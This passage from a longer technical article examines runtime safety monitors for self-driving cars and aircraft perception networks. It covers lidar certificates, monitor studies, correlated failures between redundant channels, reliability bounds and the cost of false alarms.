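Below this speed, the car always stops before hitting a stationary obstacle of the specified height, even if the network has missed it completely. For the simulated car, the limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) with an obstacle 75 centimetres high. By the formula, this corresponds to a detection range of about 21 metres. But the simulations used a delay of only 0.01 seconds. With the 0.3-second delay from the earlier lorry example, the limit would fall to about 56 km/h.

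Fog lowers the safe speed much further because it shortens the lidar's range. The paper's rule of thumb is that the range falls to a tenth of normal in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. Dense fog would therefore cut the simulated lidar's range from 100 metres to one metre, and the car would have to slow to about 13 km/h. Some other component would have to measure the fog, because the algorithm can't distinguish a lidar pulse that the fog absorbs from one that met no obstacle.

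### Testing Perception Simplex

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled objects, with each object counted once per frame. Of these, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the proof to apply. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found no real misses. They attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the object or slightly out of place, and ten to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes over several frames.

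The 7,565 cases are not independent, because the same vehicle appears in many frames. If they were, this result would support a miss rate below about one in 2,500. If each scene counts as one sample, the result only shows that the algorithm misses something in fewer than about one scene in six. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves. The test is therefore a useful check that the proof describes a real sensor, but the proof is the stronger evidence.

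In simulation, the researchers combined the monitor with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The car approached a stationary vehicle in its lane at 5 to 40 m/s, starting 10 to 100 metres away. The researchers deleted that vehicle from Apollo's list of objects. Below the safe speed, the monitored car avoided a collision as often as a car that braked fully from the start. Above it, the monitored car collided more often. All 2,400 runs, including those for comparison, used this one scene.

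The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and, trivially, those moving away from the car. It does not cover a cyclist crossing the road or a car pulling out. The proof also stops at the step that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps group the points and filter out noise to reduce false alarms, and nobody has yet proved that these steps never remove a real obstacle.

The monitor also brakes only if the main software has failed to report the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The monitor brakes until the main software detects the deer, then releases the brakes even if the car goes on to hit it. It releases them because hitting the deer may be better than hitting another vehicle, and the monitor can't determine whether it is.

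This rule would probably have kept the monitor from braking in Tempe, although the paper lists that crash among the four fatal ones that motivated the design. Uber's software had an object at Herzberg's position for more than five seconds but wrongly predicted its path, so the monitor would have counted her as detected. A monitor that braked for any solid object in the lane would have had a better chance, but it would have overridden the main software much more often.

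### Making the untrusted software prove its case

In Certified Control, Chow and colleagues' design, the untrusted software does the difficult work of perception. Before each action, the main controller must send the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action and sensor readings that show the action is safe. The monitor allows the action if the certificate passes a few simple checks, and intervenes if it doesn't.

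This works for lidar because each point is physical evidence. A reflection from 50 metres away shows that nothing solid blocked the line between the sensor and that spot. To show that the lane is clear, the controller picks points that cover it, leaving out those it considers to be snow. Chow and colleagues have the monitor check three things:

- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
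- The points extend across the full width and height of the lane.
- No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves out the branch's lidar points, the certificate has a hole and the monitor rejects it. The controller can't fill the hole with invented points, because the lidar is meant to sign each reading cryptographically. The experimental version had no signatures, but in timing tests a simple scheme signed and checked 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds. The monitor doesn't have to distinguish snow from branches. A mistake by the controller's filter leads to an unnecessary stop rather than a collision, as long as the obstacle is larger than the permitted gap.

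Certified Control also treats missing data more safely than Perception Simplex does. If fog absorbs the pulses, the controller has no distant points to put in the certificate, and the car has to stop. In Perception Simplex, missing reflections can make the road look clear.

If neighbouring points are never more than 90 centimetres apart across the lane, a car 1.8 metres wide cannot fit between them. So if the car were closer than the stopping distance, at least one beam would have hit it and the resulting point would fail the distance check. Chow and colleagues checked the lemma underlying this proof by computer for rows of up to about 100 points, and proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out the checks correctly. That code is 32 lines long. The controller that produces the certificates takes 2,162 lines, mostly from two software libraries, even though it contains no neural network.

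The size of the permitted gap determines which obstacles the proof can rule out. In one setting from Chow and colleagues, a certificate rules out obstacles wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres, but only those wider than 90 centimetres at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph (113 km/h). At that distance, it can rule out a car but not a motorcycle or a pedestrian. The controller could leave out every point on a person 50 centimetres wide without creating too large a gap. A designer can require denser points, but this makes certificates larger and slower to check.

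### Lidar and camera certificates in tests

Chow and colleagues tested the lidar certificate on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor correctly accepted certificates when the way was clear. They then hung plastic cables to imitate fallen branches and altered the controller so that it filtered out the cables as snow, and the monitor rejected the certificates. These were demonstrations, with no count of runs or error rates.

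The researchers describe several weaknesses. The monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size. The proof covers only obstacles wider than the horizontal gap between lidar points and taller than the vertical gap, so it may not cover a tall, thin pole. A horizontal bar, such as the arm of a car-park barrier, can lie entirely between two rows of points. These hazards are realistic, since Waymo's cars have hit poles, gates and chains.

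Cameras are harder to use because a pixel, unlike a lidar point, does not show distance. Chow and colleagues therefore used images to certify the position of the lane lines rather than trying to certify that the road was clear. The controller submits the image and two curves, and the monitor checks that the curves are parallel, that they are about as far apart as real lane lines (12 feet, or 3.7 metres, on a US freeway), and that the image has bright lines or edges where the curves are.

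On recorded drives from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, this monitor caught several lane-detection errors, which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected correct detections when cars queuing at a traffic light hid the lines or the paint had faded. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, too slow for a production car.

Some false lines can pass both checks. In one video, a Tesla on Autopilot almost drove into a concrete barrier, presumably because the software mistook a band of sunlight on it for a lane line. The monitor rejected the one frame that the researchers tried, but a straighter reflection might have passed. They added lidar points to the certificate to show that the lines lie on the ground. In a test with one line of tape raised on a platform, the monitor correctly rejected the lines. However, the monitor uses the controller's estimate of where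 the ground is without checking it, so this part of the controller has to be trusted as well. The monitor was also unreliable on steep or very uneven roads.

Guajardo and colleagues extended the lidar certificate to moving objects. The controller divides the points into objects and gives each a velocity. The monitor checks that each object's points are close together and move at compatible speeds, that points labelled as road are at ground level, that the points cover the whole view ahead, and that no object is within the stopping distance. In a simulation based on the Tempe crash, the monitor detected that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed, which would have triggered emergency braking. Unlike Perception Simplex, the monitor checks the distance even when the controller has detected the object.

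The simulation does not show whether the braking would have come early enough in the real crash. The checks also do not account for sensor noise or missing points. They can fail even when the controller has identified an object correctly, because neighbouring lidar points can lie far apart on an object at an awkward angle to the sensor. The controller also has to represent open sky as points at infinite distance. A real sensor would need a way to distinguish a pulse that hit nothing from one that a dark surface absorbed.

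### Predicting the network's mistakes

A monitor that cannot find the hazard might still recognise the conditions in which the network tends to miss it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a study published in April 2026 by a team from the avionics manufacturer Thales and several research institutes, divides such monitors into three kinds:

- An operating-condition monitor checks whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain, usually with fixed rules and other sensors such as GPS.
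- An unusual-input monitor compares each image with the training images and rejects it if it is too different. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.
- A model-behaviour monitor examines the network's internal values or its output for signs of an error. It might look for low confidence, boxes that flicker on and off, or, using conformal prediction, a wide margin of uncertainty.

The team built one of each for a small YOLO network that finds runways in landing images. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, drew a box that overlapped it too little, or reported a runway where there was none.

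The operating-condition monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach. It did not check the weather, because the dataset has no weather records. The unusual-input monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, the amount of detail and the number of edges, and rejected any image with an extreme value for any of these. The model-behaviour monitor used numbers from the network's last layer. It stored the range of each number for groups of correct detections in the training images, then rejected new detections that fell outside those ranges.

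Each figure in the table is a percentage of all test images. The study calls the three columns safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

| Monitors in use | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unusual inputs | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model behaviour | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Operating conditions and unusual inputs | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 |
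| Operating conditions and model behaviour | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| Unusual inputs and model behaviour | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the three monitors reduced undetected errors from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent of images. The gains were nearly additive, which the team takes as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But the monitors rejected 40.8 per cent of all images, and the network was right about most of these (31.1 per cent of all images). Of the images they accepted, the network was still wrong about 17.7 per cent, so a pilot or flight computer that received only accepted outputs would get barely more reliable information than from the unmonitored network.

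The monitors did only slightly better than chance, both at rejecting errors and at accepting correct results. If a monitor rejected 40.8 per cent of the images at random, 12.0 per cent of all images would be errors it accepted, and 32.6 per cent would be correct results it rejected. Most of the real monitors' advantage came from the model-behaviour monitor. Errors made up 38 per cent of the images it rejected, compared with about 22 per cent for each of the others. The operating-condition monitor, however, is meant to reject images from outside the approved conditions whether or not the network is right.

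In a further experiment, the team added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the same images at three levels of severity. The unusual-input monitor was very effective against some of these changes. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images, and the monitor rejected every output, right or wrong. With moderate "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of images, and the monitor accepted wrong outputs on 32.7 per cent of all images. The model-behaviour monitor was worse on most of the altered images. With the strongest noise, it caught errors on only 4.7 per cent of images.

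The team concludes that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems. The network and monitors were simple, chosen to illustrate the method, and stronger versions would probably do better. The study also scores each image separately, so its figures can't be converted into a failure rate per landing. Even so, the results are far from the requirement in the Xwing example described earlier, which allowed one failure in 10,000 approaches.

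These monitors also suit landing better than collision avoidance. The model-behaviour monitor in the study checks the boxes that the network draws. If the network draws none during an approach, the flight computer can detect the error, because there should be a runway ahead. On a road, an empty list of pedestrians is normal, and a missed pedestrian leaves this monitor with no box to check.

### Certifying a monitor that learned its limits

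According to the study, engineers can verify and certify monitors that apply fixed rules, as most operating-condition monitors do. A rule such as "reject the output beyond three nautical miles" is as easy to trace and test as the braking rules described earlier.

The other two monitors took their limits from training data. Their code is still simple, because it only compares numbers with stored ranges, and DO-178C could easily cover it. Justifying the ranges is harder. For example, if the monitor accepts an image whenever the fortieth number in the network's last layer is below 3.7, no safety requirement gives a reason to choose 3.7 over 3.5 or 4. The network's weights have the same problem, though there are far more of them. Some unusual-input monitors are themselves neural networks, and their weights are as hard to justify as those of the network they monitor.

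A developer could instead treat the monitor as a learned component and apply learning assurance to it. But under the fourth view, the monitor must meet the highest assurance level so that the network can have a lower one. EASA's initial guidance excludes learned components from levels A and B. A learned monitor could still support a function at level C or D, or add protection on top of a certified monitor.

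Measured performance could justify the ranges without an explanation of each number. But to support a miss rate of one in 10,000, the monitor would have to catch about 30,000 independent network errors without missing any. The three monitors in the runway study together missed about half of the errors.

### Which hazards need recognition

A monitor based on geometry works well when the hazard is solid, already in the vehicle's path and large enough for the sensor to detect at the stopping distance. In clear weather, a stopped lorry, a concrete barrier and a person standing in the lane at city speeds all meet these conditions. A lidar monitor can detect a traffic cone as an obstacle, but it can't identify a row of cones as a lane closure.

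This kind of lidar cannot detect a distant aircraft. With the 30 seconds of warning assumed earlier, a traffic detector has to find a light aircraft at three kilometres. Waymo's lidar has a range of 75 metres, which two aircraft closing at 100 metres per second would cover in less than a second. Even if its pulses reached three kilometres, they would be about 7 metres apart horizontally and 17 metres vertically at that distance, and could miss the aircraft. A change of slope also can't be measured in the air, because there is no road surface to measure it from. A radar could in principle measure the distance to an aircraft without recognising it, but none of these experiments included a radar. If the other aircraft has no transponder and the only sensor is a camera, the system has to recognise a few dark pixels as an aircraft.

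A pedestrian about to step into the road poses a different problem, because the lidar can already measure the person's position well. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car takes 2.6 seconds to stop. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers almost 4 metres in that time. To allow for this, a monitor would have to treat everyone within 4 metres of the car's path as a possible collision, which on many city streets means everyone on the pavement. It would also have to include every postbox of about the same size, since it cannot distinguish postboxes from people. A monitor that waits until the pedestrian is in the lane avoids these false alarms but may brake too late. The car has to recognise a child if it is to slow down before she runs after a ball, without also slowing down for the postbox next to her.

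## Do the network and its monitor fail independently?

A monitor adds little protection if it misses the same hazards as the network. The argument for runtime assurance relied on multiplying the network's failure rate by the monitor's, which is valid only if the two fail independently.

Suppose the network and its monitor each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the monitor also fails in one in 10,000 of the network's failures, so both fail together about once in 100 million hours. Now suppose 1 per cent of the network's failures have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as dirt on a window that both sensors look through. In 100 million hours the network fails 10,000 times, and the monitor fails too in about 100 of those cases. Joint failures then occur about once in a million hours, and nearly all of them are common-cause failures.

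Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, put this into a formula. If both channels fail with the same small probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), the probability that both fail is about

ρp + p².

For two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, this gives:

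| Correlation between failures | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million hours |
| 0.0001 | 50 million hours |
| 0.01 | 1 million hours |
| 0.1 | 100,000 hours |
| 0.6 | 17,000 hours |

With a correlation of 0.01, adding the second channel reduces the failure rate by at most a factor of 100, however reliable each channel is. In the earlier aircraft example, the network issued one dangerous command in 100,000 hours and the monitor missed one in 10,000 of them, so undetected dangerous commands occurred at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If shared causes made the monitor miss 1 per cent of the dangerous commands, the rate would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

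### Why separately built channels fail together

Two channels can fail together without sharing any component, because some situations are difficult for both. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that if one channel has failed, the situation is probably difficult, so the other channel is more likely than usual to fail too.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a car's encounters with obstacles happen in fog, and that both channels are faultless in clear air but miss one obstacle in 100 in fog. Each then misses one obstacle in 10,000 overall. If their misses within the fog are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle in one of every 10,000 foggy encounters, or one in a million encounters overall. If their misses were independent across all conditions, the rate would be one in 100 million. Unusual objects can have the same effect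 as fog. A person lying in the road is rare in training images, and may also be too low for a lidar monitor to detect at a distance.

Software engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Working from the same specification, each student wrote a program that decides from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 test cases. In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

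Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

The students had made the same mistakes in geometry and arithmetic. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

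The experiment covered a single problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Knight and Leveson concluded only that separate versions may be less reliable together than multiplying their failure probabilities would predict, not that they are useless. Littlewood and Rushby cite some favourable evidence from service. Airbus uses diverse programs in its flight controls, and the systems that use them have apparently had no critical failure.

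Two neural networks may also make the same mistakes because they learned from the same images and labels. Gottschalk and colleagues measured this effect in pairs of small image classifiers. For handwritten letters, the correlation between the networks' errors was 0.71 when they learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate ones. For small colour photographs, the correlations were about 0.74 and 0.65. Changing the network's architecture or starting weights made almost no difference. In the letter test with separate images, each network was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, so a correlation of 0.58 means both were wrong on about 6.5 per cent of the letters. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 1.1 per cent.

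The researchers also sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were about them. Among the most uncertain eighth, the correlation fell to about 0.25 for networks trained on separate images. Among the images the networks were most confident about, it was close to 1. A monitor that flags low confidence would therefore tend to accept the errors the networks share. Some of these shared errors may come from mislabeled images, though, where two correct networks would both count as wrong.

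Penalising the networks during training for making the same mistakes could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse. Showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different direction, to simulate different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to treat the networks as independent. These were all toy tasks with high error rates, so the figures do not transfer directly to a pedestrian detector.

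*HiBug2* (2025), which groups a network's errors by what the images have in common, is closer to road use. Four sizes of one network for estimating body posture shared errors on people who were lying down, wearing black clothes or crossing their legs. The overlap was smaller among three image classifiers of different designs, whose worst tenth of error groups overlapped by 31 per cent. Using different designs may therefore reduce the number of shared weaknesses, but many remain.

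Low correlation also takes a long time to demonstrate. At one network failure per 10,000 hours, collecting the 30,000 failures needed to support a miss rate of one in 10,000 for the monitor takes 300 million hours, which is as long as testing the combined system directly. Gottschalk and colleagues reach a similar result from the statistics of correlation. Staged emergencies are quicker, but they test the monitor on situations that engineers chose, which may be easier for it than the ones in which the network really fails.

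### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. The method applies to a complex channel A, which will fail occasionally, and a channel B so simple that it may contain no faults. They call B perfect if it never violates its critical safety requirement, however long it runs, ignoring hardware failures for simplicity. Nobody can be certain that B is perfect, so assessors estimate the probability that it is not.

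The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, which cannot happen if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, the calculation assumes the worst, that it fails every time A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

The multiplication is valid because whether B has a fault does not depend on the situation the system encounters. Fog, for example, can make A more likely to fail without changing whether B's code contains a fault.

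Suppose A fails on one demand in 10,000 and assessors put the probability of a fault in B at one in 1,000, which is within the range Littlewood and Rushby consider credible (one in 100 to one in 10,000). The system then fails on at most one demand in ten million. If B were instead a neural network that misses one hazard in 10,000, it would certainly be imperfect, and the formula would give no better bound than for A alone. Such a network might still prevent many accidents, but how many would depend on the correlation between its failures and A's. A short program that engineers can prove correct therefore has an advantage over a more capable detector.

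The bound averages over the assessors' uncertainty about whether B has a fault, so a particular fleet's record may differ from it. If B does have a fault, all vehicles with the same software have it, and in the worst case the monitor protects none of them.

The idea came from assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is a much simpler hard-wired system. But even channels this different can share a misunderstood requirement, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for common causes:

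P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

In Littlewood and Rushby's example, channel A fails on one demand in 1,000 and channel B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect. The product of these probabilities is 10⁻⁵. Adding C, the allowance for common-cause faults, which is also 10⁻⁵, gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better engineering reduced the product to 10⁻⁸, the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because C would be unchanged. British nuclear guidance recommends 10⁻⁵ as the limit for claims about common-cause faults. For a monitor over a continuously running function, a similar term covers shared mechanisms such as sensors, and Littlewood and Rushby argue that suitable design can make it small.

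The logic that connects a monitor to the rest of the system can also create a common cause of failure. In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them still counted as working, although it could not send commands to the pumps.

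Assessors' doubts about the two channels may also be linked, for instance if a failure of A makes them wonder whether anyone understood the requirements. Assessors can allow for this by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If they are 95 per cent confident in the claim for A and 90 per cent confident in the claim for B, they can be at least 85 per cent confident in the product. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the other demanding condition by replacing perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that it is practically equivalent to perfection.

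Neither change helps with sensing. A monitor checks a measured property that is supposed to indicate the hazard, but Littlewood and Rushby point out that the match between the two varies from case to case. The match therefore has a reliability rather than a probability of perfection. In 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor on the aircraft was designed to treat roll rates that high as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays.

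A proof can make a lidar monitor's code a good candidate for perfection, but it doesn't show that the lidar will measure every obstacle. A black car, for example, may reflect too little light for the lidar and also be hard to detect with a camera at night. The simple product applies to faults in the monitor's code, but the rate of misses like this has to be measured, and they may well be correlated with the network's misses.

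### When a better network weakens the monitor

The success rate of an unchanged monitor still depends on which mistakes the network makes. Suppose that a network causes 100 hazards in a million kilometres. In 90 of them, the car is about to hit a stopped vehicle, and the monitor always prevents the crash. In the other ten, another car comes from the side, too late for the monitor to help. The monitor therefore prevents 90 per cent of the crashes. Engineers then retrain the network, and over the same distance it causes only ten hazards with stopped vehicles but 12 from the side. Hazards fall from 100 to 22, but crashes rise from ten to 12, and the monitor's success rate falls to 45 per cent.

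*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports a test for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. A neural network learned to drive by trial and error, and the researchers saved it at five stages of training. The monitor used lidar and conventional software to track objects ahead, and braked if the car came too close to one for its speed. Each version of the network drove 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

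The network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, and the same drive was then replayed with the monitor. The monitor could trigger braking only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, so that an earlier false alarm could not change the outcome. The table compares the second saved version of the network with the fifth, which was the safest without the monitor.

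| Traffic | Crashes per km, network alone | Crashes prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The network alone became safer at every traffic level, but the monitored vehicle became less safe. The effect was largest with twice the vehicles, where the network alone crashed 26 per cent less often and the monitored vehicle crashed 18 per cent more often. If an engineer had measured the monitor's success rate with the second version of the network and assumed it stayed the same, they would have underestimated the monitored vehicle's crash rate with the fifth version by an average of 39 per cent across the traffic levels.

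The monitor reduced crashes with every version, and the fifth version with the monitor was still safer than the first. But the simulated car was extremely unsafe, since even the best version alone crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in normal traffic. The study also covered only one course of training and one monitor, and the monitor could not cause a crash in the test by braking unnecessarily. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not an estimate of how common it is.

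The finding weakens one of the main arguments for runtime assurance, that a manufacturer could retrain the network without repeating the safety assessment. A proof that the monitor can always stop the car in time under stated conditions still holds for any network. But the monitor's measured success rate may no longer apply after retraining, because the monitor may have to handle different hazards. If the safety case relies on that rate, engineers have to test the new network and the monitor together after each update.

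### Several learned channels instead of one simple one

Mobileye accepts that each channel needs sophisticated perception, and relies on the channels having different weaknesses. In its driverless design, one channel uses only cameras and another uses radar and lidar, and each has to model the surroundings without the other's data. The company uses the independence calculation from the start of this section to argue that testing each channel separately takes far less driving than testing the whole system.

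In their 2017 paper on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's researchers assumed only that joint failures are at most a modest number of times as frequent as full independence would predict. (In the example with a 1 per cent shared cause, the ratio is about 100.) They argued that bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, and that irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. They conceded that fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but expected cameras to miss objects and lidar to report false ones. This difference is only partly reassuring, because fog also shortens a lidar's range, so both sensors may miss the same car.

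With two subsystems, engineers have to decide what happens when the two disagree. If either can trigger the brakes, the system misses an obstacle only when both subsystems miss it, which is rare, but the false alarms from both add up. With three subsystems, the car can follow the majority. If each is wrong with probability p and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability about 3p², for both misses and false alarms.

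Majority voting works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object is in the lane, but not for the shape of the lane, because three subsystems will almost never produce exactly the same curve. Mobileye's primary–guardian–fallback design extends majority voting to such cases. The primary subsystem produces an answer, the guardian checks whether it is acceptable, and the fallback supplies another answer to use if it isn't.

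| Primary's answer | Guardian's verdict | Answer used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | Primary's | Correct |
| Correct | Rejects | Fallback's | Correct if the fallback is |
| Wrong | Rejects | Fallback's | Correct if the fallback is |
| Wrong | Accepts | Primary's | Wrong |

The car therefore uses a wrong answer only if at least two of the three subsystems are wrong. If each is wrong once in 10,000 hours and their errors are independent, the car would use a wrong answer about once in 33 million hours. If 1 per cent of errors affected the primary and the guardian together, it would use one about once in a million hours, as with two channels.

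No voting rule can correct an error that every detector makes. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) describe three ways to combine several detectors: accept an object if any detector reports it, if at least half do, or only if all do. They show that the combined reliability cannot exceed the share of cases that at least one detector gets right. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, the best possible rule finds only two of the three. Nagao and Machida propose measuring this share before choosing a rule, because it indicates how many errors the detectors have in common.

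Mobileye's design is more capable than a simple lidar monitor because its channels can recognise pedestrians and predict their movements. But none of its learned channels is simple enough to be perfect, so they don't lower the failure probability calculated with Littlewood and Rushby's formula. The argument for the design therefore depends on measurements of how often its subsystems fail together in traffic. Mobileye has published its reasoning but not these measurements.

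### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla rejects the idea that more kinds of sensor make a car safer, and began to remove radar from its new cars in 2021. Its supporters argue that people drive by sight, that roads and signs are designed for eyes, and that cameras record far more detail than radar. They see interpreting the scene as the hard part of driving, so they think effort is better spent on a stronger network and more training data. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also argued that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention", because when they disagree with the cameras, the software has to choose which data to use and may choose wrongly. Extra sensors also add cost, calibration work and more software that can fail.

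Waymo and Mobileye argue that cameras, lidar and radar compensate for each other's weaknesses. Lidar provides its own light and measures distance directly, while a camera-only system usually has to infer distance from the images. Radar measures speed and works much better than cameras in fog and glare. The companies consider disagreement between sensors useful because it reveals an error that might go unnoticed with only one kind of sensor.

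Musk's objection is partly valid for designs that merge all sensors into one list of objects. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded a useful radar measurement when the lidar detected the same pedestrian. The objection applies less to separate channels with a rule fixed in advance, such as a majority vote or braking whenever a monitor detects an obstacle too close. Such a rule can cause unnecessary braking, but the software does not have to determine which sensor is right.

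A camera-only car can have several cameras, computers and networks, which protect it against a broken lens or a failed processor. They offer less protection against low sun or fog, which can affect every camera facing the same way. The experiments with small image classifiers also suggest that separately trained networks would share many errors when they interpret the same images. The case for independence is therefore stronger with a second kind of sensor, but neither side has published joint failure rates from real traffic that would show how much that sensor helps.

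### When two channels may share a requirement

ISO 26262 lets two channels share a safety requirement through ASIL decomposition. Engineers can divide an ASIL D requirement between two channels at level B, between one at C and one at A, or between one at D and one developed under ordinary quality management. Each channel must be able to meet the original safety requirement by itself. A camera that detects pedestrians and a radar that detects only vehicles could not share a requirement to brake for pedestrians.

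The channels must also be sufficiently independent. Engineers must look for common causes of failure and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one channel makes the other fail. They check shared power supplies, processors, clocks, input data and development tools, as well as outside influences such as heat. If they find a plausible cause of joint failure, they must remove it or show that other measures control it. Two copies of the same program do not qualify, because they share the same design errors. Some work, including testing the combined channels, must still meet the original level.

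The standard sets no maximum correlation, so engineers must judge what counts as "sufficiently independent". It also deals mainly with malfunctions, so two sensors with separate power supplies and processors could pass this analysis and still miss the same pedestrian in fog. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, requires engineers to consider such conditions, but it also has no numerical test for independence.

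Some monitors would not easily meet the rule on cascading failures. The Perception Simplex monitor, for example, brakes only for obstacles that the main software has not reported, so if the main software reports an obstacle but fails to brake because of a wrong prediction, the monitor does not brake either. To assign an ASIL D braking requirement to such a monitor, a manufacturer would probably have to let it brake for reported obstacles too.

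## What false alarms cost, and whether there is a safe state to fall back to

A monitor that brakes for every obstacle it finds, even those the main software has already reported, depends less on that software but brakes more often when there is no danger. Each false alarm triggers a fallback, such as hard braking or an abandoned landing, which has its own risks. If false alarms are frequent enough, they can cause more accidents than the monitor prevents.

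### One decision in a million

A monitor that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one decision in a million is a false alarm, the average time between unneeded interventions is

1 / (36,000 × 0.000001) ≈ 28 hours.

A motorist who drives an hour a day would experience one about every four weeks. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would have 1,440 a day. To reduce the rate to one in 10,000 hours, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only one decision in 360 million. (False alarms often come in runs, because a plastic bag that fools the monitor once will probably fool it again a tenth of a second later. If they came in runs of ten, the car would brake for nothing every 280 hours, but for longer each time.)

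Suppose one unneeded intervention in 1,000 causes an injury crash, usually because the driver behind cannot stop. At one unneeded intervention every 28 hours, the monitor would cause an injury crash every 28,000 hours. Human drivers have one about every 13,000 hours, based on Waymo's benchmark and an assumed average speed of 20 mph. The false alarms would therefore cause almost half as many injury crashes per hour as human drivers have from all causes.

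Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it then misses more obstacles. Suppose the monitor gives each check a score and brakes if the score is above a threshold. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their average is 0 on an empty road and 6 when there is an obstacle.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Obstacles missed at each check |
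|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74 seconds | 0.1% |
| 4 | 53 minutes | 2.3% |
| 4.75 | 27 hours | 11% |
| 5.6 | 2,600 hours | 34% |

No threshold gives a good result in both columns. A better sensor or algorithm could make that possible by moving the two groups of scores further apart. If obstacles scored 8 on average, a threshold of 4.75 would miss only about one in 1,700 of them.

Engineers can also make the monitor wait for several alarms in a row before braking. If it waits for three, isolated false alarms have no effect, but a car at 20 m/s travels another 4 metres during the two extra checks. In the earlier example of the stopped lorry, the car would then hit the lorry at about 21 km/h instead of stopping just short of it. The monitor could start checking 4 metres earlier to compensate, but it would then react to more things that are not in the car's way.

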